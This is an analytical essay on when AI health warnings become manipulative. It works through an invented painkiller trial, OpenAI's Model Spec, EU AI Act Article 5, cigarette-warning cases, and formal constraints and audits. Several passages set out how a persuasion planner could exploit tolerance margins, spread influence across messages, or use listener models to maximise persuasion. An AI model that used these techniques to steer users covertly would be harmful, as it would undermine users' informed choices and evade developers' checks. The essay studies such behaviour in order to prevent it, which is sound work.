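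*Which nudges get support?* (2025) reports that people most support transparent nudges that engage deliberate thought. However, Michaelsen points out that surveys tend to compare different interventions, such as automatic registration as an organ donor and information about the benefits of donating. Respondents may dislike automatic registration itself rather than any secrecy about it. When people faced an actual choice, telling them about the default made little difference to how they rated it. But in two studies, people who learned about the default only afterwards thought worse of whoever had set it. An assistant that discloses its pre-ticked box only in a later notice therefore risks losing users' trust in its other warnings.

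Approval of one kind of nudge is weak evidence of approval for another. Sunstein counts warnings as nudges but notes that a legitimate objection to defaults may not apply to warnings. The developer should therefore show respondents the trial results and then ask about the actual versions. *Behavioral economics and public opinion*, which draws on surveys about 15 nudges in 18 countries, accepts that public opinion cannot settle the ethical questions. Even if most users approved of the ticked box, those with severe arthritis would bear most of the harm, so the developer should report their answers separately.

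## Checking a warning against developers' rules and the law

After testing a warning, a developer still has to check it against written rules. OpenAI's rules for its models mostly concern how a model influences people, while the European Union's ban on manipulative AI applies only where the manipulation causes serious harm or is likely to. American courts have disagreed since 2011 about whether a true warning still counts as factual when its pictures are meant to upset people.

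### OpenAI's rule against an agenda

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". A separate rule against lying also covers deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. The doubling version of the painkiller warning breaks the rule against lying if the assistant leaves out the starting risk on purpose, but arguably not if it does so carelessly.

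OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record smaller updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and organised the document around five values. Two of these matter most for warnings. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. The "red lines", which include a promise not to let anyone use the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, had not changed. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates &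 Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's announcements, shows no further revision up to 24 November.

Whether a safety warning serves the model's own agenda depends on where the goal came from. A user who asks if two medicines are safe together wants to know about a risk of bleeding, so an alarming answer serves the user's goal. If the developer has told the assistant to discourage the combination, the goal is the developer's. The case is harder when the assistant learned to prefer that users stop taking the combination because its training rewarded it each time one did. Nobody told it to prefer that outcome, and the user doesn't know that it does. Such a preference is about as close to an agenda of its own as a model can have, so the rule should cover it. But a single warning will rarely reveal the preference, since an assistant without it could use the same words.

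### Emphasis in the user's interest

Under the October 2025 rule, the model should also support users' thinking "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions". Taken literally, this has the same fault as a ban on changing beliefs, because even the plain warning is meant to influence what the user concludes. Other passages make a milder reading more plausible. The model should be forthright about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential, and should put the key points first when there are many details. On topics with several perspectives, it should give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

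On this reading, an assistant may put the bleeding figures first but may not let an account of one patient's haemorrhage dominate the screen. This standard is close to Noggle's test for salience and just as hard to apply. The phrase "certain viewpoints" suggests that OpenAI was thinking more of political and moral questions than of drug risks.

The 2026 version is more helpful. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. The model can raise these matters, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's choice as a choice the user has already made. This resembles the full-information benchmark, with a limit on how the assistant may use it. In the invented trial, 48 of every 50 informed people with mild aches stopped taking the painkiller, so an assistant could predict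 with some confidence that a new user with mild aches would stop after hearing everything. It may explain the alternatives that persuaded the others, but it must not tick "Stop" in advance, because that would treat the prediction as the user's decision.

The assistant can still give a plain recommendation, with reasons, when a user asks "Should I stop?" Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The painkiller case would make a better example because sensible users can choose differently.

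### When the developer gives the instruction

Many health assistants run on OpenAI's models but are developed by other companies. According to Releasebot, OpenAI began offering these companies configurations of its models tailored to healthcare in November 2026. A developer might instruct its assistant, "Tell users that the painkiller doubles their risk, and do not mention the starting risk."

Under the October 2025 version, the model might comply. The rule against lying is a default that a developer can override, but only with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer tells a customer-facing bot to conceal which model it runs on, and the model is supposed to do so. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to deal with developers who mislead people. The red line against manipulation overrides developers' instructions, but it doesn't mention missing baselines. OpenAI promises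 easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information only in its own consumer products, and merely encourages other developers to offer the same.

A developer should therefore not count on the model to refuse a misleading instruction. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the model may not always follow a good instruction either.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

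The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices outright, and the first, in Article 5(1)(a), is manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 left the provision unchanged.

A practice is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if it has all of these elements:

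1. **The technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 count misleading information as deceptive, as well as false information. They also accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone having intended it.
2. **Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique has the aim or the effect of substantially changing what people do, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
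3. **An impaired informed decision.** The change comes about because the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to decide on the basis of good information. A message that changes behaviour by informing people does not meet this element.
4. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to. The guidelines include physical, psychological and financial harm, and consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

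The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The persuader has to be open about the system's aims, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to weigh it and choose freely. Under these conditions, an assistant may lawfully frighten a user. The story version would be much easier to defend if the assistant said it was telling the story to discourage the combination and kept the figures visible to the user.

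The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ultimately decides what Article 5 means. The conclusions in this table are therefore only one interpretation of the article.

| Version | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | Informed decision impaired? | Significant harm likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | Not from manipulation |
| Doubling | Probably, since it misleads users about the size of the risk | Yes, for readers who overestimate the starting risk | Only for users who badly need the drug |
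| Story | Arguable, and less likely if the aim is open | Possibly, if the story crowds out the figures | Yes, if a frightened user stops the blood thinner instead |
| Deadline | Probably, since the urgency is false | Yes, if the user would have asked a pharmacist | Only for users who badly need the drug |
| Preselected | Arguable, since the tick is in plain sight | Arguable, since users know the risk but may not weigh it | Possibly, for users with severe arthritis |

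The second element is harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to establish what users would otherwise have decided. In the invented trial, 50 per cent of people stopped after reading the doubling version, 15 points more than with the plain version and 5 points fewer than with full information. A regulator who used the plain version as the comparison would see a distortion, but the developer could reply that its users decided much as informed people do. As with the story version, similar totals are not enough to settle whether the warning distorted people's decisions.

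Harm is easiest to show for the preselected version. Of every 100 people in the trial, 85 stopped and only 50 had mild aches, so at least 35 of those who stopped had severe arthritis. With full information, only 7 people with severe arthritis stopped. In a population of 1,000 users, the preselected tick would therefore lead at least 280 people with severe arthritis to stop a drug they would otherwise have kept taking, and would prevent about one serious bleed among them every two years. A year of severe pain for 280 people seems significant, although any of them could restart the painkiller at any time, and the guidelines treat reversible harm as less serious.

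The doubling version thus fits the first three elements best and the preselected version best fits the fourth, but neither is a clear breach. The assistant that recognised signs of respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait would probably fall outside Article 5(1)(a), because nothing suggests that it used a manipulative technique, even though its advice could have killed someone.

### American courts on graphic cigarette warnings

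American courts have considered true but emotional warnings in detail. In 2009 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require new text warnings with colour pictures on the top half of both sides of cigarette packs. In 2011 the FDA chose nine pictures, including a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat and a woman crying, and added the phone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW. Tobacco companies sued, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, did not let the government use their packs to advertise its own campaign.

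Much of the argument has been about *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, which was true, but had not mentioned that they might owe court costs. The Court held that a state could require him to add this. Governments can therefore fairly easily compel a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. For other information, they generally have to show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest.

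In August 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the FDA's pictures by two votes to one. The majority said they were not purely factual but "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion" and push consumers into quitting. It noted that the crying woman conveyed no information about what smoking does to health. That meant the FDA had to prove that the pictures would reduce smoking, but the agency itself estimated that they would lower the smoking rate by only 0.088 percentage points, which it could not distinguish from zero. Judge Judith Rogers dissented, arguing that a picture can be accurate, emotive and persuasive at the same time.

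Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had already taken a view closer to the dissent's. In March 2012 it upheld the part of the 2009 law that required pictures, without considering the nine the FDA had chosen. It observed that pictures can convey facts, as pictures of diseased organs do for medical students.

The FDA did not take the Washington case to the Supreme Court. In 2020 it issued a second rule with eleven warnings, whose realistic illustrations included a woman with a large tumour on her neck and a cup of bloody urine. The stated purpose of the 2011 rule had been to reduce smoking, but the new rule's was to improve public understanding of what smoking does. The FDA therefore no longer needed to show that anyone would quit. Brewer and colleagues' trial, in which pictures increased quit attempts, came out in 2016, too late for the first case.

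A federal judge in Texas struck down the second rule in December 2022, partly because people could interpret the pictures in several ways. For example, a smoker might think the neck tumour was a typical result of smoking. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit unanimously reversed the decision. It held that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial, that readers would interpret each picture together with its text, and that a fact does not become an opinion because it provokes a strong emotional reaction. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024.

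The companies had also argued that the FDA exceeded its powers, and the Fifth Circuit sent that question back to the trial court in Texas. In January 2025 the same judge postponed the rule, finding that the FDA had probably broken the law by requiring eleven warnings when Congress had specified nine. His order doesn't change the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about pictures.

These cases concern what a government may force a company to print, so they do not directly limit a developer that writes its own warnings. The judges' disagreement is still useful. The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about emotion, since almost any honest picture of a tumour will upset people. But the Texas judge had a point about likelihood. The statement "Smoking causes head and neck cancer" and the picture are both true, but neither shows how often smokers get the disease. The painkiller story has the same gap if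 the assistant shows it without the figures, and a court that asked only whether the story was factual would miss it.

### Rules about process and rules about harm

OpenAI's agenda rule is a process rule because it applies to how a message influences people, regardless of the outcome. Article 5(1)(a) includes a process test but also requires harm. Some other European laws don't require harm. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a sales message as misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer into a purchase or similar decision, "even if the information is factually correct". If the developer also sold a rival painkiller, that directive could apply to the doubling version without proof that users were harmed.

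The two kinds of rule differ most on influence that does little damage. Suppose the assistant shows the ticked box only to people with mild aches, nearly all of whom would stop if fully informed. The tick still breaks a process rule, because it selects an answer before the user has thought about the question. It doesn't break a rule that applies only when there is significant harm. Chrome's security warning, with its bright safe button and hidden unsafe link, would similarly break the first kind of rule but not the second.

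The best argument for process rules is that reviewers can apply them before anyone gets hurt. They can spot a missing baseline or an invented deadline by reading the warning, whereas serious bleeds are so rare that a developer might need years of records to show that a warning had done harm or good. Process rules also stop developers from excusing a method by pointing to its results. Their weakness is that terms like "selective emphasis" are vague enough to describe any warning, and a nervous developer might respond by making its assistant's warnings too bland to persuade a patient with failing lungs to go to hospital.

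Rules based on harm allow frightening messages and convenient defaults that help people. They also suit heavy penalties, since few people would want a regulator to fine a company 7 per cent of its turnover over a ticked box that hurt nobody. But they miss small losses spread over many users. They also require someone to decide what counts as harm. Counting only bleeds, for example, leaves out the pain relief that people lose.

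The process rule is more useful to a developer writing a warning, and the harm rule helps the developer decide which warnings to test first. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to start from harm, but it should still ask for the evidence a process rule would need, including the instructions the developer gave and the other versions the developer tested. Without that evidence, the regulator cannot tell a manipulative warning from an honest one that caused harm.

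## Writing a constraint an AI can plan under

A human reviewer can judge whether a warning's emphasis is fair, but a planner needs a condition it can compute before it sends a warning. Researchers have proposed several such conditions and tested a few, mostly on simulated listeners. Each condition blocks some misleading warnings but not all of them.

### Six candidate constraints

Suppose a message consists of evidence e and presentation p. The user reads both, forms a belief about the danger, and stops taking the painkiller with probability P(a | e, p), where a is the act of stopping. A planner that gains whenever a user stops will look for the e and p that maximize this probability. A constraint limits which messages the planner may choose.

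| Constraint | The planner may send a message if |
|---|---|
| Literal truth | every statement in it is true |
| Belief | readers' beliefs are no further from the truth after reading than before, on a proper scoring rule |
| Equal effect | the share who stop is within a set margin of the share after another presentation of the same evidence |
| Benchmark | the share who stop is within a set margin of the share among fully informed people |
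| Evidence only | the presentation affects decisions only by helping readers understand the evidence |
| Disclosure | the system would be willing to tell readers what technique it is using |

The invented trial provides enough figures to apply the first four. The margins are 5 percentage points, and the equal-effect column uses the plain version for comparison. The belief column assumes people guessed a yearly risk of 10 in 1,000 before reading anything. The true figure is 4 in 1,000, so their squared error was (10 − 4)² = 36, and a warning fails if it raises that error above 36.

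| Version | Literal truth | Belief (squared error) | Equal effect (gap from plain) | Benchmark (gap from 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Passes | 0.25, passes | – | 20 below, fails |
| Doubling | Passes | 1,296, fails | 15, fails | 5 below, just passes |
| Story | Passes | 1, passes | 23, fails | 3 above, passes |
| Preselected | Passes | 0.25, passes | 50, fails | 30 above, fails |

The belief constraint rules out the doubling version, which makes readers' squared error 36 times as large. It allows the preselected version because the tick doesn't change anyone's estimate. The equal-effect constraint rules out the preselected version, but it also rules out the patient's story, which comes closest to the benchmark. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to the doubling version, because that version changes the evidence by leaving out the starting risk.

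The benchmark needs both a ceiling and a floor. A ceiling of 60 per cent alone would prevent overshooting, but it would still allow the planner to give the plain version or say nothing. Adding a floor of 50 per cent rules out the plain version because of the facts it omits, and the belief and benchmark constraints together then allow only the story.

This is worrying because the story gets the wrong people to stop. If the developer applies the benchmark to each group separately, the share who stop after reading the story is 38 points too low among people with mild aches (58 per cent against a benchmark of 96) and 44 points too high among those with severe arthritis (58 against 14). None of the four versions then passes both constraints.

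A narrow margin also requires a large trial. With 400 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval for the story's 3-point gap runs from about −4 to 10, so the true gap could well exceed 5 points. If the true gap is 3, the developer would need about 4,700 people in each group to show that it is below 5.

### Scoring what readers believe

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty that depends on what happens. The rule is *proper* if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Squared error is strictly proper. If a user puts the risk at q and it is really r, the expected penalty is

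r × (1 − q)² + (1 − r) × q² = (q − r)² + r × (1 − r)

Only the first term on the right depends on the user's belief, and it is zero when the belief is correct.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* comes closest to testing a belief constraint, but it uses a different measure. This measure, "belief misalignment", is the change over a conversation in the absolute distance between a listener's beliefs and the truth. A language model plays the listener. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deception, and belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79. A measure of how far beliefs moved in any direction had a slightly lower correlation, 0.74.

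The researchers then trained a small Llama model that played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, and penalised it for misalignment. The trained model's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model, but its persuasion score was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. The researchers do not consider this a significant sacrifice, although it is about a quarter of the score. Ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues roughly halved misalignment, to 0.25, with almost no loss of persuasion.

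Absolute distance works for settled facts, such as whether a house has a garage, but for risks it can favor a false belief over a true one. Suppose a developer compares each user's estimate with whether that user later has a bleed. Users who believe the risk is zero will have an average error of 4 in 1,000, while those who correctly believe it is 4 in 1,000 will have an average error of about 8 in 1,000. A planner trained on this score would learn to convince everyone that the risk is zero.

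In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs with statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance". They rewarded the model using a strictly proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability that a reader of the text gave to the right answer on related questions. Forecasts based on its text were about as accurate as those based on text from models trained for factual accuracy, and significantly better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

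Band and colleagues did not test warnings, and their method assumes that the text does not affect the answer to the question. A warning can change the outcome it predicts, because a user who stops taking the painkiller lowers their risk from 4 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The developer should therefore score what users believe would happen if they kept taking it, whether or not they do.

Even a strict limit on false beliefs can allow a large change in behaviour. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge, and the same arithmetic works for a hazard alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds in every dangerous case and half of the safe ones, and the user acts if danger is at least as likely as safety. A user who initially puts the chance of danger at 33 per cent raises it to 49.6 per cent after an alarm and does not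 act. If a worrying phrase has first moved the user to 33⅓ per cent, the alarm raises their estimate to 50 per cent, and they act every time it sounds, which is in about two thirds of cases. The phrase moved the user's initial belief by only a third of a percentage point, so a limit of half a point would allow it.

Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical when the speaker's signals are fixed and at least one of them can occur whatever the truth is. People act at different thresholds, so the jumps would partly average out across a large population. But an assistant that writes for one user at a time can look for that user's threshold.

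### The listener model as a tool for manipulation

To apply a belief constraint before sending a message, a system has to predict what the reader will believe, and a manipulator needs the same prediction. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, show how useful such predictions are for persuasion. They trained a small model to persuade simulated people in 1,800 scenarios and tested it on 120 more, in areas including healthcare and financial advice. After each turn, they asked the simulated listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before, and measured the probability of a "yes". They rewarded the persuader whenever these probabilities rose.

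The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version trained without these readings and 25.8 per cent for the best untrained model. None of the three questions concerned whether the listener's beliefs were accurate, and the experiment did not measure how pressured the listener felt. A developer could replace the questions with "How many people in 1,000 have a serious bleed?" and reward accuracy using much the same training setup, but someone else could just as easily change the questions back. Because the listeners were all language models, it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to people.

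Dütting and colleagues checked their listener model against humans, though only for one text. They asked 55 people and two language models how a clothing company's slogan and product description would make customers see its products, and GPT-5.2's estimates closely matched the human average. They then used GPT-5.2 to stand in for customers while language models rewrote the slogan and description for a fictional brand. The rewritten texts scored higher than the real company's, though GPT-5.2 also did that scoring.

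### Neutral presentations, disputed benchmarks and margins

A developer can apply the equal-effect constraint without knowing a listener's beliefs, but it requires a neutral presentation for comparison, and none exists. If the developer treats the story as neutral, the plain version fails by 23 points. Comparing every presentation with every other does not help. In the earlier example with the default reversed, only 25 per cent of users stopped when "Continue" was ticked, so even the plain version would fail by 10 points. The nearest test, by Giannouris and colleagues, measured wording rather than readers' decisions. Nobody appears to have trained a model under this constraint or the benchmark.

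The benchmark gives a definite target, but people can dispute it. The informed share ranged from 52 to 58 per cent depending on the pharmacist and the order of topics. If the benchmark is 52, the story version fails by a point, and if it is 58, the doubling version fails too. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in attempts to define harm. Under one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, but the answer depends on what would have happened instead. A frightening warning that prevents a bleed does good compared with silence, but the fright may have done harm compared with a plain warning that would also have prevented the bleed.

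A planner can also use a benchmark to excuse paternalism. It could close the plain version's 20-point gap with a frightening picture and satisfy the constraint. Some of the people swayed by the picture would reach the decision they would have made anyway, but not for good reasons. Others would be among the 4 per cent of people with mild aches who carry on after hearing everything. The benchmark describes a group, and a planner that treats it as the right answer for each member takes the decision away from them.

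If the constraint allows a margin, a planner that gains from each user who stops will aim for the top of the permitted range every time. With a million users, an extra 5 percentage points means 50,000 more people stop. The planner could also spread its influence over several messages. If the constraint allows 5 points per message and compares each message with the user's position just before it, four messages could raise the share who stop from 55 to 75 per cent without breaking the rule. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that systems which optimise over longer periods have more opportunities to manipulate. The developer should therefore measure the effect from the start of the conversation, and require the gaps across many different warnings to average close to zero, because honest errors should fall on both sides of zero.

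### Removing the planner's reason to use fear or inertia

Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The benchmark limits harm but leaves the planner with an incentive to push users as far as it can. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives remove the planner's incentive to influence anything the developer treats as delicate. If the developer treats the user's beliefs as delicate, the planner has no reason to warn at all, but the developer could treat only the user's fear, haste and inertia as delicate.

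The planner would then score each message in a hypothetical world where the user believes whatever the message leads them to believe, but is exactly as frightened, hurried and inert as after the plain warning. The ticked box gains nothing over the plain version, because it works through inertia. The story gains only as far as it helps the user understand what a bleed is like. The doubling version works through a false belief, so it keeps its full advantage, and this method would need a belief constraint as well. Together, the two would deal with the doubling version and the ticked box without anyone having to decide how many people ought to stop.

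This is a formal version of the evidence-only constraint. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in words, separating persuasion through facts and sound reasons from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. They admit that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. They also accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, so a developer who treated all fear as delicate would rule out some legitimate warnings.

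Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in two simulations. In one, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A health assistant built this way might not frighten a user on purpose, but it could still take advantage of a user who was already frightened.

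The second simulation was a content recommender that treated users' preferences as delicate. Their preferences still drifted, but less than under an ordinary recommender, and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if what it does without that incentive is harmless, and a clumsy sentence can terrify a patient without anyone intending it. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that experiments cannot identify effects along separate paths beyond a single time step without further assumptions. A trial that tried to separate the effects of fear from those of belief would face the same difficulty.

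### Limiting the loss of usable information

A 2026 proposal measures changes to a choice in bits. An encrypted sentence contains as much information as the original in the usual mathematical sense, but a reader without the key can't use it. *Usable information* takes this into account:

usable information = uncertainty about an outcome without the text − uncertainty with the text

Both terms assume the best prediction a given kind of reader could make. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) applies the idea to online shops, where both people and AI agents now choose products. In the paper's model, a seller adjusts a listing to maximise the information machines can use, without reducing the information people can use by more than ε bits.

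In a comparison of over six million Etsy listings from before and after ChatGPT's release, the later listings contained 0.143 bits more machine-usable information about whether GPT-5-mini would select the product, out of a possible increase of 0.355 bits. In a separate study with human participants, the information people could use changed by −0.015 bits (95 per cent interval −0.044 to 0.014). The data are observational, and the human figure relies on people's own estimates of how predictable their choices were.

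A developer could apply the human half of this condition to warnings by ruling out any redesign that removes more than ε bits of the information readers can use. If ε were small, the doubling version would fail because it omits the starting risk. The preselected version would pass because the figures are still on the screen. Frey and Ethayarajh intend the condition to cover what people could do with the information, whether or not they typically do it.

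Bits can also measure whether decisions still depend on people's own circumstances. In the invented trial, there are 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether a fully informed person will stop, and knowing whether they have mild aches or severe arthritis removes 0.58 bits. After the story, knowing this removes none, because 58 per cent of each group stop. A constraint that required a message to preserve most of those 0.58 bits would reject the story without setting a target for how many people should stop. It would also need a check on direction, since a message that got exactly the wrong people to stop could score just as well. This use of the measure seems untested.

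### Disclosure and purpose

The disclosure constraint is the easiest to write and probably the weakest, since a pre-ticked box can keep much of its effect after people learn about it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire in cases of guilt trips and other emotional pressure. Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

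None of the six constraints directly addresses why the system chose its message. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that nudges someone to stand up. The agent may do this because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, or mainly because an insurer wants them to comply with its programme. The wording and effect could be the same in both cases, and current frameworks do not reliably distinguish them.

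Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for intent by changing the environment and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. A developer could simulate a user on whom stories have no effect. If the assistant switches to deadlines, and then to ticked boxes when deadlines fail, it is probably planning to get users to stop. An assistant that told the story to explain what a bleed is like would have no such reason to switch.

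### Replacing a safe message only after a check

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared path-specific objectives with *shielding*, which starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a better-performing one that passes a check. The check used a definition of deception that Ward and other researchers had developed for causal games, which are diagrams of how players' decisions affect one another. Under this definition, a speaker deceives a listener about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the claim, and the speaker does not believe it.

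In the first of two small games, a player who might be weak or strong tries to avoid an attack, and both methods produced an honest player. In the second, the speaker knows a number and the listener bets on it. The speaker usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The agent trained with shielding learned to report the number honestly. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the listener, and the method had removed that path from its objective. Users of a health assistant are in much the same position as this listener, since they depend on the assistant for the number.

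In these games, a listener counts as believing a claim if they act as though they had seen that it was true and would have acted differently on seeing that it was false. A user who leaves "Stop" ticked out of inertia would do the same either way, so by this definition they have no belief about the risk, and the shield would find no deception. A shield for warnings would therefore need a second check to detect defaults.

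Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible situation because their games were tiny. A developer of a health assistant can't, but can still borrow the design. The safe default message would give the plain figures and the facts about pain relief. The assistant could replace it only with a message from a short list, all of which had already passed the belief and benchmark tests on real readers, separately for people with mild aches and people with severe arthritis. A separate program would hold the listener model and return only "pass" or "fail", so the assistant could not use it to search for the most effective wording.

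The list limits how far the planner can exploit a margin, because the planner cannot invent a message that only just meets the constraint. The list also removes much of what an AI system could offer beyond a leaflet. Some users would understand an explanation written for them better than anything on the list, but they would not get it until someone had tested it.

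## Auditing an AI system's warnings

An audit checks which warnings an assistant actually sends, whereas a constraint limits which ones it may send. Auditors often count *manipulative cues*, which are features of a message, such as an appeal to fear or false urgency, that they treat as signs of manipulation. They can use a second language model to do this across thousands of conversations. But auditors who rely on these counts can miss misleading warnings and flag honest ones.

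### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people. Each experiment covered one topic (public policy, finance or health) in one country (the UK, the US or India). Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic and rated it again. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one with few side effects. Afterwards they could act on their view, for example by giving up part of their bonus to try a supplement.

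The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of about equal size. The first read a set of cards. The second talked to a model that had a covert goal of promoting one option and instructions not to deceive anyone. The third talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative cues. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many people who initially leaned against the promoted option changed sides.

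| Subject | Read cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the model changed more minds than the cards, but telling it to manipulate made no significant difference. In health, the model did better than the cards only when told to manipulate. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, which may have made them unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects.

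Because the cards were as one-sided as the models, the study cannot isolate the effect of selecting facts. It also did not test warnings about real dangers.

People's actions did not always follow their beliefs. In the health experiment, the model instructed to manipulate changed more minds than the cards did, but it did not significantly increase the share of people who gave up money for the supplement. Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit money in the health and policy experiments, although their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

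A judging model then searched the public policy conversations for eight cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's responses when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had a covert goal but no such instructions. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and "othering" (attributing bad qualities to an out-group). But using cues more often did not significantly change participants' policy opinions or actions, so the number of cues is a poor guide to a message's effect.

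Cues may still matter because the process of persuasion can itself do harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish this kind of harm, such as damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from harm caused by the outcome. On that view, inventing a danger wrongs the user even if the user ignores the warning.

### Why fear seemed to persuade less

In conversations where the AI model appealed to fear or guilt, participants were less likely to move towards its position or act on it. Othering and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more change in belief. These correlations don't establish that the cues caused the differences, because the AI model chose when to use them and they were not randomly assigned. It may have turned to fear when a participant kept disagreeing. Fear may also have backfired, as Witte's model of fear appeals predicts when people see no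 workable way to avoid the danger.

Suppose a model talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn ones. Whatever it says, 70 per cent of the open-minded people and 20 per cent of the stubborn ones change their minds. It uses fear on 10 of the open-minded people and 50 of the stubborn ones.

| People who came round | With fear | Without fear |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 7 of 10 | 63 of 90 |
| Stubborn | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
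| All | 17 of 60 (28%) | 73 of 140 (52%) |

Fear has no effect on anyone in this example, but it appears to cut the success rate almost in half.

The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Five cues and four outcomes, for example, would require 20 tests, and on average one would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if no cue had any effect. They present the analysis as exploratory and have already revised these results once, after finding an error in how they filtered the data. To learn whether fear works, they would need to randomly select the conversations in which the model may use it.

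The researchers counted an appeal to fear only when the model exaggerated a real danger or made one up, so even a causal result would not show how people respond to fear that fits the danger.

### Whether an honest warning would count as manipulation

The eight cues come from a longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues, who group the ways in which AI systems persuade people into six mechanisms:

- building trust and rapport
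- seeming human
- personalising messages
- deceiving people or hiding relevant facts about the source
- using manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering, guilt and threats
- altering the choice environment, for instance through defaults, framing and cherry-picked facts

They rate deception and manipulative strategies as the most likely to harm people's ability to decide, and personalisation as the least likely.

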